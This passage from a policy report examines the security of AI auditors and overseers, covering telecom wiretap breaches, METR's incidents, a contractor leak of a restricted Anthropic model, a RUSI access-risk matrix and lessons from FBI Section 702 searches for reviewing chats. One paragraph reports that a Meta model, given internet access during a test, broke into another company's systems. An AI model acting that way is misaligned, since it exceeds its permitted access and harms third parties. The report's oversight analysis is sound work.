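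Greece later issued an international arrest warrant for a CIA official, Courthouse News reported. The journalist James Bamford (2015) alleges in *A Death in Athens* that the Greek government had secretly worked with American agencies to bug the network for the 2004 Olympics, and that the agencies kept the software running afterwards and used it to spy on their hosts. If he is right, the affair began with access that the government had granted.

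### Salt Typhoon and the American wiretap systems

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American phone companies to design their networks so that the police can carry out wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into many of these networks. The group reached about 80 providers in the United States and abroad, as well as the communications of some 150 prominent people, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had also stolen customers' call records and copied information that the police had requested under court orders.

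In December 2024, a senior FBI official said that the Salt Typhoon hackers had reached the wiretap systems without necessarily entering through them. At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network first. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) had repeated earlier reports that the hackers entered three large carriers by exploiting the wiretap systems, and the privacy group EPIC still gave that explanation in March 2025. The FBI relies on wiretaps and has a motive to defend them, but its account is more specific and draws on forensic analysis.

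On that account, the hackers could have done much of the damage without any wiretap system, because phone companies keep call records for their own purposes. But the companies held the police requests only because they carry out wiretaps, and a foreign intelligence service could use those requests to learn which of its agents the United States was watching. Many of the breached systems also lacked proper logs. In December 2024, officials did not know the full extent of the intrusion and could not say for certain that the hackers were gone.

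Overseers' own records attract thieves too. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on networks it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The breach exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, and the FBI said the intruders got in through a third party. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) could not confirm reports of a link to China. An AI company's file of referrals to the police would be similarly valuable to thieves, since it would show who was under suspicion and might quote what they had typed.

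### METR's stolen key and exposed database

METR, which has had unusually deep access to AI companies, had two security incidents in 2026. It sorts the information and model access it holds into four tiers. The first is published data, and the second is unpublished data and keys for public models. The third covers non-public models, models without their usual safeguards, and reasoning that the developer hides from users. The fourth covers company secrets such as training methods and release dates. METR keeps the third and fourth tiers behind internal barriers.

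In March, a researcher with no access to those two tiers was using a METR key on a personal cloud server. A fault left the server open to the internet for several days, and somebody stole the key. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

According to METR (2026), nobody noticed sooner because its ordinary work involves huge numbers of requests and a steady stream of odd error messages, so heavy use did not look suspicious. METR also received no bill that might have alerted it, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

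In May, a flaw in a tool on METR's public website could have let an outsider read unpublished test results. The tool's database was supposed to contain nothing above the second tier, but some sensitive third-tier data had got in by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. Around the same time, hackers searching METR's systems for weaknesses tried this tool in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

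METR had learned of the hackers from a tip-off and had shut down nearly all its public services. A few days later it put the faulty tool back online without spotting the flaw.

This is METR's own account, and METR made minor wording changes after showing a draft to several AI companies. But an outside security firm checked the findings on the first incident, and the details are unflattering to METR. METR already held a recognised security certificate when both mistakes occurred.

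The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. A small auditor is a tempting target because it can have access from several developers without having a developer's security department. METR hired a security lead only after these incidents. Its tiers limited the damage in March, when the stolen key opened only models that anyone can pay to use. They gave less protection in May, because a tier protects only data that staff have stored in the right place. Developers could also have helped by setting a spending alert on the free credits, which might have revealed the theft within days.

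### Leaks through contractors and partners

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected companies because it was so good at finding ways to attack software. A small group in a private online forum got unauthorized access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in, Fortune (2026) reported. The group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems, The Next Web reported.

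These reports describe a contractor, but an auditor with early access to a restricted model could leak that access in the same way. The group apparently got use of the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is the closest precedent for giving weights to auditors, though Meta had shared the model with far more people than any audit would need.

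Private conversations have leaked through a partner as well. In October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber, Notion and the coding company Cursor each traced a breach of their own systems to the one at Fireworks. Notion's exposed data included transcripts of users' chats with its AI assistant. Uber's alarms never went off, because the intruder was using valid credentials. Fireworks needed these companies' data to provide its service, not for oversight, but an outside overseer that stored flagged chats would also create another place they could leak from.

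An evaluator's mistake can also let a model reach outside systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, for giving one of its models internet access during a test. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that the model then broke into another company's systems. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three developers involved the same testing firm. Because there are so few specialist evaluators, a weakness at one can affect much of the industry.

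### A map of the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to identify the dangers that each kind of access creates. Its May 2026 report, by Hurel and colleagues, draws on three workshops and advice from 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies. It lists seven categories of risk, plus an eighth, "weaponisation", for the harm that may result. A matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

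Two types of access show the contrast:

| Risk | What it means | Asking questions and reading answers | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Copying the model, or training an imitation on its answers | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Learning enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Altering the model so that it behaves differently | Not applicable | High |
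| Safety bypass | Getting round the model's safeguards | High | High |
| Accidental exposure | Revealing sensitive information by mistake | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Stealing an evaluator's password or key | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Exploiting access that stays open after the work ends | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Using the model to cause real harm | Medium | High |

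The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and do not measure how often anything goes wrong. Some also rate risks that have little to do with auditors in particular. The ability to ask a model questions is rated "high" for safety bypass, but every customer has that ability once the model is on sale. The rating matters more for an unreleased model or one without its usual filters.

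Fine-tuning counts as changing the internals. If auditors fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers, and the developer deletes it afterwards, they can't alter the model that the public uses. The "high" rating for manipulation would then overstate the danger.

The matrix also covers test questions and results, which can include restricted hazard material. It lists their contribution to accidental exposure as high, but lists this type of access among the least risky overall.

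Google supported the project and is one of the companies that decide whether to let evaluators in. A list of everything that could go wrong is useful to a company that wants to refuse. But the report argues against blanket restrictions, and its finding that even chat access carries some risk weakens the case for treating only deep access as dangerous.

### The auditor's share of the risk

A company that refuses an auditor for security reasons should compare the risk the auditor would add with the risk it already runs. Its own staff can steal from it or lose their passwords. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets about the data centres where Google trains its models.

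Suppose, using invented numbers, that each employee who can copy a model's weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a theft, through a bribe, a mistake or a stolen password. If 500 employees have that access, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 39%. Giving the same access to five auditors who are each ten times as risky raises it to 42%. If only 20 employees have that access, the chance is 2%, and the same five auditors raise it to nearly 7%.

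The objection is strongest from a company that guards its weights well. A company that lets hundreds of its own staff copy them can hardly claim that five more people would add much risk. An auditor who meets this objection could reasonably ask how many employees already have the same access.

The example assumes that the auditors can copy the weights. If they instead work on the developer's servers or through an enclave, a thief who breaks into their office won't find a copy. The thief might still find a password, which is why Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically and require a second proof of identity. They also recommend checking an evaluator's security before giving it access and requiring it to report any breach.

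Such requirements cost money, and strict ones could drive out small auditors and leave developers' secrets with a few large firms. Developers could pay for some of the protection or match the requirements to what the auditor holds. A key to a public model, for example, needs little more than a spending limit and someone who can cancel it quickly.

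## Do overseers abuse their access, and do safeguards stop them?

An overseer whose passwords are secure can still misuse the information it is allowed to see. The most detailed official record of such misuse is about FBI agents who searched a store of intercepted messages for Americans' names without good reason. The agents weren't overseeing AI, but a chatbot company's safety reviewers do similar work when they search private messages the company already holds for signs of danger.

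### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The agencies could not target Americans, but they also collected messages that Americans sent to targets. FBI agents did not need a warrant to search the FBI's share of the data, which covers about 3% of the targets, for an American's name or email address.

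An agent had to be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search would find some, and word the search so that it didn't bring up unrelated material. Until 2024, agents could also look for evidence of ordinary crimes.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department auditors found few problems until about 2016, when improper FBI searches began to increase. Many agents misunderstood the rule and searched for anything suspicious about people without a specific reason to expect a result. A tool that searched for many names at once multiplied their mistakes. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, held that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

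The searches continued in 2020 and 2021, when agents looked up people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Some agents didn't know they were searching intercepted messages, because the FBI's systems included the Section 702 data unless the agent opted out. The FBI had chosen that setting so that nobody would miss a threat.

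Most of this misuse looks more like carelessness and a habit of checking everyone than a plan to spy on opponents. That should give AI companies little reassurance, because careful hiring may keep out a malicious reviewer but won't stop a conscientious one from running one more search to be safe.

### Fewer searches, and what that proves

The number of searches has since fallen steeply. The figures below come from ODNI and from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviewed the bulk collection of phone records in 2014.

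| Period | FBI searches for Americans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 3,171,012 | Nearly all came from one user's searches for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat |
| Second half of 2021 | 223,041 | Agents had to opt in to the Section 702 data, and lawyers had to approve batches of 100 or more |
| December 2021 to November 2022 | 119,383 | The FBI stopped counting repeated search terms, and began requiring senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists |
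| December 2022 to November 2023 | 57,094 | From September 2023, lawyers had to approve every batch, and agents had to write their reasons before searching |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 5,518 | In April 2024, Congress required approval for every search for an American |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | 7,413 | The 2024 law applied throughout |

An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, reports a 94% drop in FBI lookups of Americans between 2022 and 2025. Agents very probably look up far fewer Americans than they used to, and the surveillance court said in 2024 that the decline alone made the FBI's practices less intrusive. But the fall from 2021 is only partly due to better behaviour. It also reflects one user's unusual project and a new way of counting. The 2024 law doesn't fully explain the later fall, because the FBI had tightened its own rules seven months earlier.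 The latest figure is also 34% higher than the previous one, an increase ODNI calls slight.

The biggest problem is that the FBI didn't count every search. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a tool that the online law journal Just Security calls an "advanced filter function". An agent viewing a foreign target's messages could choose from a list of people in contact with the target and read only their communications. Choosing an American was much like searching for that American by name. But the FBI didn't record the agent's reasons, require approval or audit the search, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a law institute that wants warrants for these searches. The Justice Department told the court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025.

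The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a more innocent explanation. The tool narrowed results that an agent had already obtained, and nobody at first considered this a separate search. The department later decided that it was one, and use of the tool is now recorded. That may well be what happened, but the counts are still missing.

The gap also affects the claim that agents now obey the rules. Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches from the first year of the 2024 law and found that 127 broke the FBI's procedures, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Only 68 broke the central rule that a search must have a good reason and be suitably narrow, mostly because agents made typing errors or forgot to set limits. The inspector general relied on these findings without rechecking individual searches and warned that one year was too short to show a lasting change.

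The real figures for uncounted searches are probably lost, but a hypothetical example shows how much those searches could matter. If agents made another 5,000 searches through the filter and a fifth were improper, the compliance rate would fall to 92%, and there would be almost nine times as many improper searches.

A low count can also hide another kind of harm. Officials told PCLOB that paperwork, constant audits and fear of punishment may deter agents from justified searches, which could cause them to miss a threat. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some agents read through the data by hand instead. If so, they may see more private messages than a search would have shown them, even as the statistics appear to improve.

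### A repealed law still in use

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and that the FISA court reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center calculates that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target unless Congress acts.

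The government wants Congress to restore FISA Section 702, possibly through the annual defence bill. As of 18 November nobody had settled whether the bill would include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The main disagreement is over whether agents should need a warrant to search for Americans.

Congress is debating this without a published version of the court's latest ruling. According to a New York Times report cited by The American Prospect (2026), the judge who renewed the programme on 17 March also objected to tools agencies use to process the messages. The Brennan Center says the FBI was using another filter like the one it had switched off, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA had similar tools. If that is right, the 2025 figures are incomplete too.

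The 2024 law gave the government 180 days to review such rulings for release, and that deadline passed in September. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the continued secrecy is illegal, and EPIC is suing to obtain the ruling. Until the government publishes it, outsiders have to judge the safeguards mainly from the government's own favourable statistics.

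### Former partners and bedroom cameras

Some insiders misuse access for personal reasons. In a 2013 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the NSA's inspector general listed 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems since 2003. Several involved partners or former partners. One member of the armed forces looked up six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day with access. An audit detected the searches four days later. Another employee listened to foreign women's phone calls for about five years, and investigators learned of it only because one of the women suspected him.

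Twelve cases in a decade is few for such a large agency. But there were probably others, since several of the twelve came to light only because the culprit confessed, in some cases when facing a lie-detector test.

Ring, a maker of home security cameras that Amazon bought in 2018, had much weaker controls. According to a 2023 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, Ring once gave every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's videos. In the summer of 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women's cameras, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, a supervisor at first replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor took the report seriously only after noticing that all the recordings he watched were of "pretty girls".

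Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete what it had developed from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. The Federal Trade Commission said Ring couldn't tell how often its staff had abused their access, because until 2019 it had no basic system for detecting such abuse.

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't show how many employees opened a conversation without a proper reason. The lack of a known scandal at an AI company would mean little if the company wasn't checking for improper access. If Anthropic's log of reviewers' access works as described, the company should be able to count such cases and could publish the number.

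### Chat logs kept for a lawsuit

Purpose creep can happen even if everyone follows the rules. In 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The newspaper wanted to look for ChatGPT answers that reproduced its work, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. Business customers with zero data retention and customers on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan were exempt.

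OpenAI stored the logs separately and let only a small legal and security team see them. Its duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

The parties then fought over a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only relevant chats, arguing that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, under a court order limiting who could see the chats and how they could use them. District judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. He reasoned partly that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps.

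These protections were substantial, but removing a name doesn't always hide the identity of someone who has described an unusual illness or a family dispute. The case matters for safety review because a court can order a company to produce only the records it has. If a company keeps a flagged chat for two years in case reviewers need it, litigants can also request it during that time.

The purposes of Section 702 have grown too. In 2023 the surveillance court let the NSA search the intercepted messages for foreigners applying to travel to the United States, at first only to look for links to terrorism. In 2024 Congress added the drug trade to the law's definition of foreign intelligence, and the travel checks now cover drug trafficking. Congress and the court authorised these changes openly, but someone who accepted the programme in 2008 as a defence against terrorism might not have accepted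 all its current uses.

### Approval by somebody else

Prior approval is meant to stop people who wrongly believe their search is justified. The best evidence that it works comes from the FBI's batch searches. Auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. Once lawyers had to approve every batch, auditors found only a few, even though agents ran about five times as many searches in batches in 2025 as in 2024.

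Those lawyers work for the FBI, so their approval is a second opinion and not independent authorisation. The surveillance court is independent, but it approves the programme's rules once a year and doesn't see each search in advance. It can still force changes. In February 2025 it refused to let the agencies use Section 702 against drug trafficking until the NSA and the CIA added a stricter standard for Americans' information to their rules. The court approved the amended version in April, and the February order was the only refusal among its three orders that year.

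Civil-liberties groups want a judge to approve each query for an American's messages. A federal court in New York has ruled that such a query counts as a separate search under the Fourth Amendment, according to Nextgov's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025). Intelligence officials reply that warrants would slow urgent investigations. That objection was stronger when agents ran millions of queries. At the 2025 rate, judges would receive about 20 requests a day.

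A warrant requirement is harder to apply to searches meant to help the person concerned. The FBI estimates that it used 786 search terms in 2025 mainly to protect the Americans it was searching for, such as possible victims of hackers. A judge can't issue a warrant based on suspicion of someone who has done nothing wrong, though the law could let the victim consent instead.

Britain requires independent approval for individual warrants as well as bulk ones. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must normally approve it before it takes effect. The Commissioners refuse only a tiny fraction of applications. The low refusal rate could mean that officials prepare applications carefully because they expect a judge to read them, or that the judges are too deferential, and the rate alone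 isn't enough to tell which.

An approver also depends on what the applicant discloses. In 2019 Adrian Fulford, who then led the Commissioners, found that MI5, the domestic security service, had long known of serious problems in how it stored and deleted intercepted data but had given the Commissioners a misleading picture. The Commissioners had been approving warrants on the assumption that MI5 handled the data lawfully. So a company that set up an independent panel to approve access to chats would also need to let the panel inspect what reviewers did after it granted access.

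### Written reasons and complete logs

A written purpose makes a vague suspicion easier to challenge, provided agents have to give a real answer. In 2019 the FBI began asking agents to justify searches for Americans, but they could pick a ready-made reason from a menu. The surveillance court doubted that this met the requirement, and in 2021 the FBI made agents write their own explanation. At first they could write it after searching but before reading the messages. Since 2023 they have had to write it before searching. PCLOB thinks this probably makes agents check the rule earlier. It also makes it harder to invent a justification that fits the results.

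Logs can expose people who break the rules, knowingly or not, as the four-day NSA audit shows. Ring is an example of what happens without them. A log must also cover every way of reaching the data. The FBI recorded ordinary searches in detail but not agents' use of the filter, so the statistics made the controls look better than they were. At an AI company, someone who can use an engineering or analytics tool to search chats could bypass the safety team's controls in the same way.

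Somebody also has to read the logs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) examined a different FBI power, the "assessments" that agents can open before a full investigation. The FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the assessment rules and admits that this probably undercounts them.

### Expiry and notice

When permission is temporary, overseers have to make their case again to keep it. Section 702 has always had an end date, and Congress has generally used each renewal to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Without that deadline, the government would have had less reason to accept the 2024 reforms. But a sunset clause puts limited pressure on the government if collection can continue for nine months after the law expires. The end date can also remove safeguards.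 The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American, but that duty was due to end by 20 April 2026.

Notice lets people challenge access that they would otherwise never discover. The New York ruling came from the case of Agron Hasbajrami, who pleaded guilty to a terrorism offence in 2012. The government told him only two years later that it had obtained some of its evidence under Section 702. He could then contest the searches, and a judge eventually found them unconstitutional, although she didn't exclude the evidence.

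Most people whose names the FBI searches never face trial and never learn of the search. Members of Congress are an exception, because the 2024 law generally requires the FBI to notify them if it searches for their names.

A chatbot company could tell users when a person has read their conversation. Immediate notice could ruin an investigation, so the company could wait 90 days, and a named official could renew the delay. Most recipients would be innocent, and some would be upset. But notice would let them complain about a bad decision, and the company would learn how often its reviewers open chats that turn out to be harmless.

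### Penalties and outside review

Penalties should deter deliberate misuse, but organisations often apply them weakly. Many of the NSA employees in the 2013 letter resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. Since 2023 the FBI has imposed escalating consequences for repeated careless searches, and it refers reckless or deliberate ones to internal investigators. The inspector general thinks this has helped. But some agents reportedly avoid justified searches, which is a risk of punishing honest mistakes too readily. A company would do better to retrain a reviewer who misreads a rule and dismiss one who looks up an ex-partner.

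The other safeguards do little good if the people being checked also decide whether the checks are working. The inspector general concludes that the FBI's past problems came to light because of oversight. Yet the FBI's internal audit office has repeatedly had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the bureau moved to put the office under another division and eliminate its director's position.

PCLOB has also lost much of its independence. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702* states that President Trump illegally fired members of the board, leaving only one, a former Trump appointee. PCLOB's 2026 report is a staff document that no quorum voted on. Its facts are still useful, but its favourable conclusions carry less weight than the 2014 findings of a full board whose members disagreed in public.

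The report also records a rise in searches about politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, that deserves outside scrutiny. The FBI attributes the rise to operational need and agents' growing familiarity with the procedure, but told PCLOB that it hadn't formally studied the reasons. Auditors found few breaches among these searches. Even so, approval from the FBI's deputy director offers little protection if the pressure to search comes from the top.

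### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes a person could die while an overseer waits for approval. Well-designed rules let the overseer act first and require someone else to review the decision soon afterwards. In Britain, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant without a Judicial Commissioner's prior approval, but a Commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to approve it. If the Commissioner refuses, the interception has to stop, and the Commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. In the United States, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but the government must apply to the surveillance court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally can't use the information unless it indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

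Emergency exceptions can undermine a rule if officials use them too often, so the number of uses is worth publishing. ODNI's figures are encouraging. In the year to November 2025, the FBI reported no batch searches that skipped approval because of an emergency. It also reported no searches for Americans under an exception that lets agents look purely for evidence of a crime if a life is at risk. Either approval was fast enough or agents were reluctant to invoke the exceptions.

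When an American chatbot company reports a user to the police in an emergency, no judge has to review the decision afterwards. The company could partly make up for this by sending each emergency referral to an independent reviewer within a few days. A reviewer who disagreed could have the company delete its copies, correct what it told the police and restore the user's account. But nobody could undo a visit by armed officers, and the police would still know what the user wrote.

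That is a reason to define an emergency narrowly. If Anthropic's staff saw the San Francisco messages well before they called the police, they had time to ask someone outside the team for approval first.
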